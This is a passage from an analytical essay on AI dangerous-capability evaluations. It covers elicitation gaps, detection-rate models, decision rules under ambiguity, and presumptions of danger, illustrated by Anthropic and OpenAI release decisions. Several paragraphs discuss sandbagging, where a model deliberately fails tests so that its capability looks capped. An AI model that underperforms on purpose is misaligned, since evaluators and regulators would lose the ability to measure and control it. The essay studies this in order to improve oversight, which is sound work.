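An evaluator could find a plateau when varying each input alone and still miss a large gain from changing two together. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives a small example, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. One method made several independent attempts and kept the best, while another used feedback to revise a single attempt repeatedly.

| Method | Solved with 1,000 tokens | Solved with 5,000 tokens |
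|---|---|---|
| Best of several attempts | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Loop with feedback | 57.8% | 93.3% |

Suppose an evaluator starts with the best-of-several method and 1,000 tokens. Raising the budget alone doesn't help (the small drop is within the noise), and switching to the loop alone makes the score much worse. Making both changes raises the score to 93%, and with 20,000 tokens the loop solves at least 97.8% of the tasks. An evaluator who tested each change only separately could therefore wrongly conclude that 80% is about the limit. Testing every combination could prevent this mistake, but ten inputs with only two settings each already make 1,024 combinations.

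Small shortfalls can also add up, so a test that is nearly right in every respect may still give a score that is far too low. *Frontier Lag* calculates that if nine inputs each retain 90% of the best achievable performance, and their effects are independent, the model shows only 39% of what it could do. At 95% each, it shows 63%. These figures are only illustrative, because real inputs are not independent and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Barnett and Thiergart raise the related worry that a model may narrowly fail each component of a dangerous task and so look safe, yet pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt.

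Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder still, because there is nothing to vary. Curve-fitting does not solve this problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates the ceiling that scores would approach if a given process kept producing prompts forever. The estimates look fairly solid on most of its six benchmarks, where the curves had already flattened, but each applies only to prompts from that process and is "never a bound over all prompts". A bound over all prompts would be useless anyway, since on a test with fixed answers it would always be 100%, presumably because some possible prompt contains the answers. Latent capability therefore has to mean what a relevant attacker could get from the model without already knowing the solution.

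Sandbagging defeats the plateau test more directly. A model that fails on purpose can keep failing whether it has one million tokens or 100 million, which produces a flat curve. An evaluator who saw only the curve would take it as strong evidence of a limit. Planted-capability tests, in which evaluators hide an ability in a model and try to recover it, offer only limited evidence about this part of the gap.

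### Whether the remainder can have a probability

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, thinks probabilities can eventually cover much of this remainder. He expects evaluators to be able to forecast a range of capabilities and treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of, say, a 95% range crosses the threshold, although he does not expect any method to prove that a model will never show a capability. The forecast would draw on measured trends in how scores rise with effort and how fast elicitation methods improve. It could estimate what an attacker with a million dollars might get out of the model a few years from now. Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, think that even much more thorough testing of the present kind would not produce an upper bound.

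A probabilistic bound requires knowing how likely the tests are to catch a dangerous model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They place all dangers on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each level, which is the rate at which they detect that a model has reached it. The evaluator reports the highest level detected. If the sensitivity is constant, the chance of missing that a model has crossed the threshold is

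probability of a miss = e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

In one example from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the model has reached 10. If the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, they miss the crossing 8% of the time. If the evaluators have few tests for the most severe dangers, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to 41%. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive lowers it to 9%. Evaluators therefore gain the most by improving tests just above the threshold, although Bova and colleagues warn that those who test only there will not see danger building up below it.

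The same equation can give an upper bound. If sensitivity is constant, the gap between the detected and the actual level follows an exponential distribution (leaving aside the bottom of the scale), with a mean of one divided by the sensitivity. As before, the 95% bound is three times the mean, which is 6 units for a sensitivity of 0.5 and 1.5 units for a sensitivity of 2. Hobbhahn hopes for this kind of bound, which would turn the elicitation gap into an ordinary measurement error with a guard band.

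The sensitivity is hard to estimate. Bova and colleagues assume that it is known, that a single scale can rank all dangers, and that the tests never give a false alarm. They concede that these assumptions "are unlikely to hold in practise", and after looking at two real sets of evaluations, they leave estimating sensitivities to future work, along with the upper-bound version of their model. False alarms matter a great deal in METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sandbagging would be worse, since it could push the sensitivity towards zero across the whole scale, and dividing three by a number near zero gives a result too large to serve as a bound.

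Hobbhahn's case is strongest for token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their results kept improving, but at large budgets each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the one before. Once gains start shrinking like this, a straight line extended from the latest part of the curve will tend to overestimate later scores, as an upper bound should. A line drawn too early could underestimate them, because the gain per tenfold increase rises to a peak before it falls. This kind of forecasting is still new, and AISI lists as an open question whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones.

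The evidence on training is more mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well models can perform after standard further training, given the computing power used in their initial training. The estimated ceiling was stable on some tasks, where an evaluator could reasonably rely on it, but it moved over time on others, notably mathematics. An upper bound for mathematics would also have had to allow for that movement, and the same may be true of dangerous capabilities that depend on similar reasoning.

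The change in late 2025 is stronger evidence against Hobbhahn. An evaluator who had collected every known gap from larger token budgets up to that autumn would have concluded that extra tokens rarely matter much. A 95% bound based on those cases would probably have been far too low for the models that came next. AISI's forecasts of progress between models were also too low. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months, in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and by May two new models had "substantially exceeded" both trends. These forecasts were about new models, so they do not directly test a bound on a fixed one. But a bound for a new model has to draw on experience with older ones, which can go out of date within months.

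Barnett and Thiergart are right about the strict claim, which Hobbhahn does not dispute. Their position seems too sweeping for a single input, because a well-measured plateau makes a large hidden gain from that input less likely. For the gap as a whole, the two sides disagree about whether past gaps are similar enough to future ones to support a probability, which is Knight's question about the factory owner.

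A track record could settle part of it. Evaluators would publish a 95% bound for each new model and later count how many of those bounds were exceeded through better elicitation. By the same arithmetic as for repeated failures on a test, 59 bounds in a row would have to hold before evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty fail. Collecting that many would take a long time, and the bounds would look more reliable than they are, because people lose interest in old models and stop trying to get more out of them.

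For the model that scored 40% against a threshold of 50%, an assessor might therefore be able to report that ten times the tokens would probably add at most 3 points with the present scaffold. That would remove one reason for doubt and leave a gap of 7 points. No one can currently give a well-founded probability that a new scaffold, an untried combination or an end to sandbagging would close that gap, so the pass/fail rule has to work without one.

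## Choosing a decision rule without probabilities

The assessor still has to decide what to do with the model that scored 40%, although nobody can say how likely its latent capability is to reach 50%. Decision theorists have studied choices like this since the 1940s and proposed several rules that do not need a single probability. The rules differ in how cautious they are and, more importantly for anyone writing a pass/fail rule, in whether evidence can change the verdict.

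Suppose the assessor has three options and can roughly estimate the loss from each, in arbitrary units. The columns refer to the model's latent capability.

| Option | Loss if the model is below the threshold | Loss if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Release with light safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| Release with heavy safeguards | 10 | 20 |
| Hold back | 30 | 30 |

Heavy safeguards make a harmless model less useful, a loss of 10, and they stop most but not all of the harm from a dangerous one. Holding the model back gives a loss of 30 either way because nobody benefits from it. Heavy safeguards are better than holding back in both columns, so the choice is between light and heavy safeguards. This would change if heavy safeguards worked less well, as they would if the developer published the weights and users could remove the safeguards.

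If the assessor knew the probability p that the model is above the threshold, the choice would be simple:

expected loss with light safeguards = 100p

expected loss with heavy safeguards = 10(1 − p) + 20p = 10 + 10p

Light safeguards have the smaller expected loss only if p is under 1/9, or about 11%. The assessor therefore needs only good reason to think that p is above or below 11%, not an exact value, but the evidence may not support even that.

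### Planning for the worst case

The most cautious rule is maximin, under which the assessor chooses the option with the best worst outcome. This means maximising the minimum gain or, with losses, minimising the maximum loss, so statisticians also call it minimax. Wald recommended it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) for problems where no prior probability exists or the experimenter does not know it. The worst losses in the table are 100, 20 and 30, so an assessor who follows maximin chooses heavy safeguards.

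*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) applies the same idea to regret. An option's regret in a given state of the world is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that state. Savage called this quantity "loss" because he thought "regret" too emotional, but later writers prefer "regret". The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

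| Option | Regret if below | Regret if above | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Heavy safeguards | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hold back | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Both rules favour heavy safeguards here, but they can disagree. If heavy safeguards let through twice as much harm, so that their loss above the threshold were 40, maximin would favour holding the model back, because the worst loss from holding back is 30. Minimax regret would still favour heavy safeguards, because holding back would reduce the loss by 10 if the model is dangerous but increase it by 20 if it is not.

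These results assume that the assessor must pick one option outright. Savage also allows a random choice, and an assessor who gave the model light safeguards with a probability of 1/9 could lower the largest expected regret from 10 to 8.9. However, a regulator seems unlikely to announce that it would choose safeguards by lottery.

Savage defends minimax regret on the practical ground that someone may argue for another option from long experience, but cannot promise that its largest regret will be as small. This defence is most persuasive when the guaranteed maximum regret is small compared with what the alternatives risk, as it is here (10 against 80). But the rule can also give silly advice. Under minimax regret, a person offered an even-money bet in the 1950s that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970 should have flipped a coin, even though almost anyone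 would have been happy to bet against it.

Minimax regret also depends on which options are available, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, release with no safeguards, which gains 80 if the model is below the threshold and loses 300 if it is above. Every other option now has more regret in the first column because it gives up that gain. The largest regret is 80 for light safeguards, 90 for heavy safeguards and 280 for the new option, so under this rule the assessor should switch from heavy to light safeguards. Savage credits this objection to Chernoff and compares the switch to a customer buying a duck instead of a chicken on hearing that the butcher has geese. A developer who knew that the regulator used this rule could exploit it by proposing a reckless option and withdrawing it at the last moment.

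### When no evidence can discharge the burden

Maximin does not have this problem, but it makes testing pointless. Savage describes a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. The old one is worth 1 unit if it is sound, but will cause an injury equivalent to losing 10 units if it is not. Someone who follows maximin throws the old ladder away, however strongly tests suggest that it is sound.

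The same thing happens to the developer. Suppose it offers a test that misses only one dangerous model in a thousand, and asks for light safeguards for any model that passes. If the model is above the threshold, the expected loss under this policy is

0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 100 = 20.08

Heavy safeguards for every model would have a worst loss of 20, and using the test would raise it to 20.08. An assessor who follows maximin must therefore reject the test, even though it would reduce the loss by almost 10 on each harmless model if false alarms are rare. The two policies would tie under maximin only if the test never missed.

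Under pure maximin, the developer can therefore meet the burden of proof only with certainty. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot set an upper limit on capability, certainty is not available. A regulator might want this result for some models, but it would be more honest to require heavy safeguards for all of those models and avoid the cost of testing them.

An assessor who minimises regret can use the test. The regret from relying on it is 80 times the miss rate if the model is dangerous, and 10 times the false-alarm rate if it is harmless. With a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the regrets are 4 and 1. The largest regret falls from 10 to 4, and a model that passes gets light safeguards. Savage shows that, if people can choose at random, almost any relevant observation reduces the largest regret. But this calculation needs the test's error rates, and nobody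 knows the miss rate for capability tests. If the miss rate reaches 12.5%, relying on the test is no better than giving every model heavy safeguards, and a model that sandbags could push the rate much higher.

### Ellsberg's urns

A rule should allow for evidence without assuming that the evidence yields an exact probability. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a choice in which many people seem to reason this way. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and each ball is red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and you aren't told the mix in the other. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

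Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or black. If they were acting on probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn. Those two chances must add up to 100%, so no probabilities fit the choices.

Knight had compared the same two situations forty years earlier and concluded that a person who did not know the mix would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's respondents did not bet this way. He gathered his evidence informally, by asking people what they would do, but he cites a nearly identical experiment by Chipman with similar results. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Seeing a few balls drawn from it, such as two red and two black, made people only slightly less reluctant to bet on it.

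A single urn shows more exactly which principle people break. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now wins in both, and adding the same prize to both bets should not reverse a preference between them. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle and makes it an axiom of his theory. The people who break it seem to prefer known odds. The chance of red is one third and the chance of "black or yellow" is two thirds, while the other two bets have unknown odds.

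Ellsberg concludes that people consider ambiguity as well as how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem. Ambiguity depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of their information about those likelihoods. People facing ambiguity can still know something. In the single urn, for example, they know that a third of the balls are red. An assessor who has a score, an error bar and a plateau in the token budget is in a similar position, though probably a worse one, since the colours in the urn are at least known.

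### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians think people who bet this way are making a mistake. Savage proves that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as though they had a probability for every event and chose the option with the best expected result. Bayesians hold that if the evidence is poor, the probability should already reflect that. Ellsberg imagines a Bayesian complaining that cautious people count the worst possibilities twice, first when they form an estimate and again when they refuse to act on it.

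Suppose the assessor, after considering everything, thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold. The expected loss is 5 with light safeguards and 10.5 with heavy ones, so choosing heavy safeguards adds 5.5 to the expected loss by the assessor's own estimate. To a Bayesian, an assessor who chooses heavy safeguards, even without stating a probability, is in effect betting that the chance is above 11%.

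This is a serious argument, and Ellsberg does not claim to refute it. He reports that a number of sophisticated people kept to their choices after thinking about the axioms, and that Savage was among them when last tested. They say they would trust their best estimate when betting pennies, but that with high stakes they also want to know how badly they could do if the estimate is wrong. Savage's opinion of worst-case rules did not improve, and in his 1971 preface he listed minimax among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. But he conceded that his theory could not distinguish the probabilities people feel sure of from those they do not.

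*Making decisions in large worlds* notes that Savage also thought Bayesian theory was valid only in a "small world", where people can always consider the possible consequences of a decision before making it. It argues that people need to look beyond Bayesian theory in a large world, where some possibilities cannot be considered until they arise. A capability evaluation looks like a large world, because someone may draw out the capability with a method that nobody has invented yet.

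The Bayesian advice to choose a probability seems hard to beat for a private decision. It works less well as a public rule, because the developer and the regulator may have different probabilities and no reason to accept each other's, and the advice doesn't settle whose to use.

### Using a range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offer a compromise in which the decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability in the set and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

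This explains the preference for the known urn. If someone thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, their lowest expected winnings there are $30 whether they bet on red or black, compared with $50 for a bet in the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, all but two of which are standard. The first, certainty-independence, requires that mixing both options with the same sure outcome leave their ranking unchanged. It replaces a stronger condition that would rule out Ellsberg's choices. The second, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. For instance, someone who flips a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn turns an unknown chance into an even one. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as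 if they had a set of probabilities and followed this rule. The theorem does not specify which probabilities belong in the set.

Applied to the table, the rule gives different verdicts for different ranges of p:

| Range for p | Worst expected loss, light | Worst expected loss, heavy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 20 | heavy |
| 0.02 to 0.4 | 40 | 14 | heavy |
| 0 to 0.08 | 8 | 10.8 | light |
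| exactly 0.05 | 5 | 10.5 | light |

Holding back always has a loss of 30, so the rule never selects it. The first row is pure maximin and the last is the Bayesian method, so both are special cases of the same rule. In the rows between them, evidence can change the outcome. If good tests lower the top of the range from 0.4 to 0.08, the developer may use light safeguards, even though nobody has proved that the model is below the threshold.

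The expected losses of light and heavy safeguards both rise with p, so the worst case is always at the top of the range, and the bottom makes no difference. The developer therefore has to show that the highest reasonable probability is below 1/9, which is a much weaker claim than that the probability is zero.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls an option "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. With a range from 0 to 0.08, light safeguards pass this test, so the developer and the regulator should agree even if they favour different probabilities within the range. With a range from 0.02 to 0.4, neither light nor heavy safeguards are better throughout. The paper then completes the ranking cautiously, by comparing worst cases, and calls the result "subjectively rational".

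A burden of proof also decides cases that the evidence leaves open. Comparing safeguards by their worst case puts the burden on the developer, because heavy safeguards have the lower worst-case loss whenever the range extends past 1/9. Comparing them by their best case would put the burden on the regulator. With the range from 0.02 to 0.4, the lowest expected loss is 2 for light safeguards and 10.2 for heavy ones, so the developer could use light safeguards unless the regulator showed that the whole range lay above 1/9.

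Ellsberg proposes a less strict rule that gives some weight to the best estimate:

score = confidence × expected loss at the best estimate + (1 − confidence) × worst expected loss in the range

Confidence in the best estimate runs from 0 to 1, and the rule picks the option with the lowest score. Suppose the best estimate is 5% and the range extends to 40%. At a confidence of 0.25, light safeguards score about 31 and heavy ones 13, so the rule picks heavy safeguards. At 0.9, the scores are 8.5 and about 10.9, so it picks light ones. The choice switches at about 0.83. The rule reflects how people become less cautious as they learn more, but it gives the developer and the regulator a second number to argue about. Raising the confidence has the same effect as lowering the top of the range towards the best estimate, so a rule-writer loses little by using the range alone.

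### How wrong the estimate can be

Any rule based on a range assumes that someone can say where the range ends. Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, describes info-gap theory, a method for cases where nobody can. He recommends worst-case planning when an analyst can identify a meaningful worst case, but warns that planning for everything the laws of science allow may be too conservative to be useful. In info-gap theory, the analyst starts from a best estimate, asks how wrong it could be before each option's result becomes unacceptable, and chooses the option that can withstand the largest error.

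Suppose the best estimate is again 5%, and the assessor will accept an expected loss of up to 15. Light safeguards stay within this limit until p reaches 15%, an error of 10 percentage points, and heavy safeguards until p reaches 50%, an error of 45 points. Heavy safeguards are therefore more robust, and the assessor did not have to say how large the error might be to show this.

The verdict depends on the limit, however. If the assessor will accept a loss of only 10.8, light safeguards are acceptable until p reaches 10.8%, but heavy safeguards only until it reaches 8%. The stricter limit therefore favours lighter safeguards, which seems backwards. This happens because heavy safeguards cause a loss of at least 10 even if the model is harmless, leaving at most 0.8 for losses from harm. A regulator who cares mainly about preventing harm would therefore need a separate limit for harm. Ben-Haim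 accepts such reversals because he thinks the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs.

Critics doubt that the method is new. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) claims to prove formally that info-gap's robustness model is a special case of Wald's maximin. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich also objects that the theory examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate that may be far from the truth. Ben-Haim replies that the amount of error an option can withstand shows how far from the estimate one can still be confident.

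The reply is partly right, and 45 points is a lot of room for error. But to decide whether 10 points is enough for light safeguards, someone still has to judge whether a larger error is plausible, which is the same question about the top of the range. Info-gap theory seems most useful for showing how much the answer matters.

### Who sets the range

The developer may use light safeguards if the top of the range is 0.11, but not if it is 0.12. Whoever sets the range can therefore decide the case while appearing only to describe the evidence. A regulator who dislikes a model can call 0.4 reasonable, and a developer who wants to release it can call 0.08 the highest figure any serious person would accept.

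A panel of experts would spread this power among several people without removing it. Suppose one expert thinks that p is 0 and another thinks it is 0.2. The worst expected loss over this range is 20 for light safeguards and 12 for heavy ones, so minimising it leads to heavy safeguards, which the more worried expert prefers. Savage suggests a different rule for groups, which minimises the largest regret that any member expects. The first expert expects a regret of 10 from heavy safeguards, and the second expects a regret of 8 from light ones, so the group chooses light safeguards if it doesn't randomise between the two.

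Savage notes that members of such a group might lie about their probabilities to sway the decision. If the worried expert claimed a probability of 0.3, their expected regret from light safeguards would rise to 17, and the group would choose heavy ones. He also calls the rule undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or twenty do. Taking the worst case over the experts' range has the same two faults.

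The other rules give someone the same power through a different choice. A Bayesian regulator can choose the probability, an info-gap analyst can choose the acceptable loss, and a developer can change a minimax regret verdict by adding an option. The losses in the table matter as much as any of these choices. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model with light safeguards were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would fall from 1/9 to 1/99, and even a probability range of 0 to 0.08 would require heavy safeguards. With an explicit range, people can at least see what they disagree about, and an outsider can ask for the reasons behind the 0.4.

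Settling the method before anyone knows the result gives better protection. A usable rule would state the range for a model with no relevant evidence, which kinds of evidence lower its upper limit, and by how much. For example, the upper limit might start at 0.4, fall to 0.2 after a well-measured plateau in performance as the token budget increases, and fall below 1/9 only after evaluators had also met a stated standard of elicitation effort. This would prevent the regulator from raising the range out of dislike for the developer, and the developer would know in advance what evidence it had to produce.

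These numbers would be partly a matter of convention. No current method can derive a well-founded upper limit on p from a plateau or a month of red-teaming, for the same reasons that nobody can put a well-founded probability on the elicitation gap. A track record of earlier bounds might eventually support better figures. Until then, a regulator who writes 0.2 into the rule is deciding how much assurance to require, and should say so instead of presenting the number as a measurement.

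### How much evidence to require before deciding

Two assessors might both estimate a 5% chance that the model's capability is above the threshold, one after running a standard test for an afternoon and the other after spending three months trying different tools, budgets and training methods. The second estimate is clearly a better basis for releasing the model.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this difference the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but it adds weight either way because the judgment rests on more relevant information. Ellsberg's ambiguity is a similar but broader idea. He thinks ambiguity can remain high even when there is plenty of information, if the sources conflict or are unreliable. Ten test reports that all used the same poor scaffold would be an example.

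The legal scholar Dale Nance uses Keynes's idea of the weight of evidence to explain why a tribunal may require a fuller body of evidence before it decides. A tribunal that asked only which side the existing evidence favours would reward a party for leaving out evidence it could easily have produced. To avoid this, the tribunal first considers whether the record is complete enough to support a decision, and only then whether the evidence meets the standard of proof.

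The same separation would help with capability tests. If the developer shows only a 40% score on a weak test, the assessor can refuse to lower the range because the developer has not yet done the obvious further tests, without arguing about whether the chance of exceeding the threshold is 5% or 15%. This works like a burden of production. It also reduces the incentive to test badly, since a low score on a weak test no longer helps the developer.

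The requirement must be limited to evidence that someone could reasonably obtain. If an assessor could demand results from elicitation methods that nobody has invented, the developer would face the same impossible burden as under maximin. More tests may also increase the doubt. If a new scaffold raises the model's score from 40% to 48%, the assessor has more evidence but also more reason to keep the upper estimate of the model's capability high.

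Waiting for a fuller record also carries a loss, because the model must have some status in the meantime. Given the losses in the table, heavy safeguards are the best interim choice. They limit the loss to 20 if the model proves dangerous, and if it does not, the loss is 20 less than from holding it back.

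## Setting a default presumption and saying what rebuts it

A default presumption gives a model a status while an assessor waits for better evidence. Courts use presumptions in the same way. In many common-law countries, a court presumes that a missing person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years. The family can then settle the estate. Evidence that the person is alive rebuts the presumption if a judge finds it good enough.

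A presumption about a capability threshold needs the same four parts. The rule-writer has to specify which event triggers the presumption, whether the assessor then treats the model as above or below the threshold, what evidence would rebut the presumption, and who judges that evidence.

OpenAI uses a small presumption of this kind in tests of biological knowledge. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, the model refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 8.3% of the time, so the presumption adds about 8 points to its score. Anyone can see when the presumption applies and how much it changes the score. Presumptions about latent capability are harder to write, because test results don't show when a scaffold was missing.

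The rule must also specify how much a rebuttal has to achieve. Under Rule 301 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a party facing a presumption in a civil case only has to produce evidence against it, and the burden of persuasion stays where it was. Some other rules shift the burden of persuasion as well. If a developer submitted a month of red-teaming that found nothing, this might be enough under the first approach to remove a presumption of danger, and the regulator would then have to prove its case. Under the second, the developer would lose unless the red-teaming convinced the judge.

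### Which way to presume

A regulator could treat every model as below the threshold until someone shows that it is above. The best argument for this is that a negative is hard to prove. If developers had to show that a capability was absent, a model that only sorts emails would fail along with one that breaks into networks. The resulting safeguards would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In cybersecurity, defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, so restricting a harmless model would hinder people who repair software.

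The first reason to treat a model as above the threshold until someone rules it out is that releasing a dangerous model could kill a great many people, while holding back a harmless one delays its benefits. If tests often miss dangerous abilities, finding none is weak evidence that the model lacks them. The developer also has more money, more staff and better access to the model than any outside evaluator, so it can investigate more easily. Drug makers carry a similar burden, since they have to pay for trials and wait for approval before they can sell a drug.

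The argument from the stakes depends on how likely the danger is. Given the losses in the earlier table, heavy safeguards are worthwhile only if the model has more than about an 11% chance of being above the threshold. A model that scores close to the threshold may well meet that condition, but the email-sorting model is very unlikely to.

A rule can therefore combine the two presumptions. The assessor treats a model as below the threshold until a warning sign appears, then as above it until someone rules that out. The warning sign can be much weaker than proof. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly worked this way since 2025, and their decisions show that the outcome depends heavily on what counts as a warning sign.

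### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that reached a capability threshold, defined as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that the policy also required them if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

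Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic had still not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for these protections. After the previous launch, it had decided to protect its next, most advanced model even if tests had not yet shown a need, so it activated the protections partly on the basis of a forecast.

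The presumption had drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that monitor inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests too, and they used a moderate amount of extra computing power. The company also strengthened its security to protect the weights, for example by requiring two people to authorise access. It could lift these measures if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

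Anthropic also determined that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. It relied on the same doubtful kind of testing to rule out this higher threshold, although such testing could not settle whether the model had crossed the lower one. This is reasonable if the model is far enough below the higher threshold, but somebody has to decide how large that margin must be.

A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards may be identical, but if Anthropic has made any other promise that takes effect when a model reaches ASL-3, treating a model as ASL-3 only as a precaution might not trigger it. A rule that sets a presumption should therefore list everything that follows from it.

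OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each risk category. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, High means the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

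OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold for High capability. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This is a good reason for a presumption. Evaluators who only ask whether each model is much better than the last can miss a series of small steps that crosses a threshold.

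The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On a set of hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

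Part of SecureBio's testing also went wrong. The agent began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of searching at length, and it scored below o3 on those questions. An assessor who relied on this score would have seen no warning sign.

OpenAI's presumption led it to add several safeguards, including training the agent to refuse suspicious requests and sending potentially unsafe ones to experts for review (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence and recommended it to other developers.

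### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same presumption to cybersecurity for the first time. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It assigned a test to each skill and set a "canary" threshold for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability.

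Its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had the opposite default. OpenAI called that model very capable in cybersecurity but placed it below High. The results for the two models differ less than the verdicts suggest:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (simulated networks) | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
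| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading defences | 52% | 53% |

The improvement on the Cyber Range is substantial. But OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is OpenAI's test for consistency. OpenAI ran its 34 challenges three times each, so a three-point difference is about three of 102 attempts. If the canary threshold lay between the two scores, those few attempts shifted the burden of proof.

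GPT-5.2-thinking, another older model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's tests of network attacks (100%) and of finding and exploiting flaws (80%). Irregular had run the older model with different scaffold software, which may explain the difference. If so, whether a model crosses the canary thresholds depends partly on its scaffold.

Requiring a model to pass all three tests also makes it easy for a dangerous model to miss the trigger. OpenAI's reasoning is sound for latent capability, because a model that lacks one of the skills should not be able to cause this kind of harm, but the tests measure only demonstrated capability. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of bringing out the skill in a dangerous model, and the tests are independent. All three would succeed only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so almost half of dangerous models would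 keep the favourable default.

If passing any one of the three tests were enough, 99% of dangerous models would trigger the presumption, but so would more harmless ones. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of passing each test, 27% of harmless models would trigger it, compared with 0.1% if all three passes were required. A rule-writer could choose something in between, such as two passes out of three.

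The evidence for a High rating was still incomplete. OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders to notice and disrupt an attack, and the model failed the hardest exercise in evading detection. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks under realistic constraints. If the rule had been to treat models as below High until someone showed otherwise, these failures would probably have been enough for the developer to avoid a High rating.

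Because of the decision, people had to log in to use the advanced cyber features, and frequent users of the riskiest ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI tells users in *Cyber Safety* that it sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model. The line between a presumption and a finding also soon blurred. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the model "hits 'high'", and reported in the same article that the company lacked "definitive evidence".

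### Astra

The stakes were higher with Astra because OpenAI's framework requires action on a Critical model even if the company does not plan to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not finished testing Astra when it announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model met this definition. The announcement followed a few days of strong test results and expert assessments.

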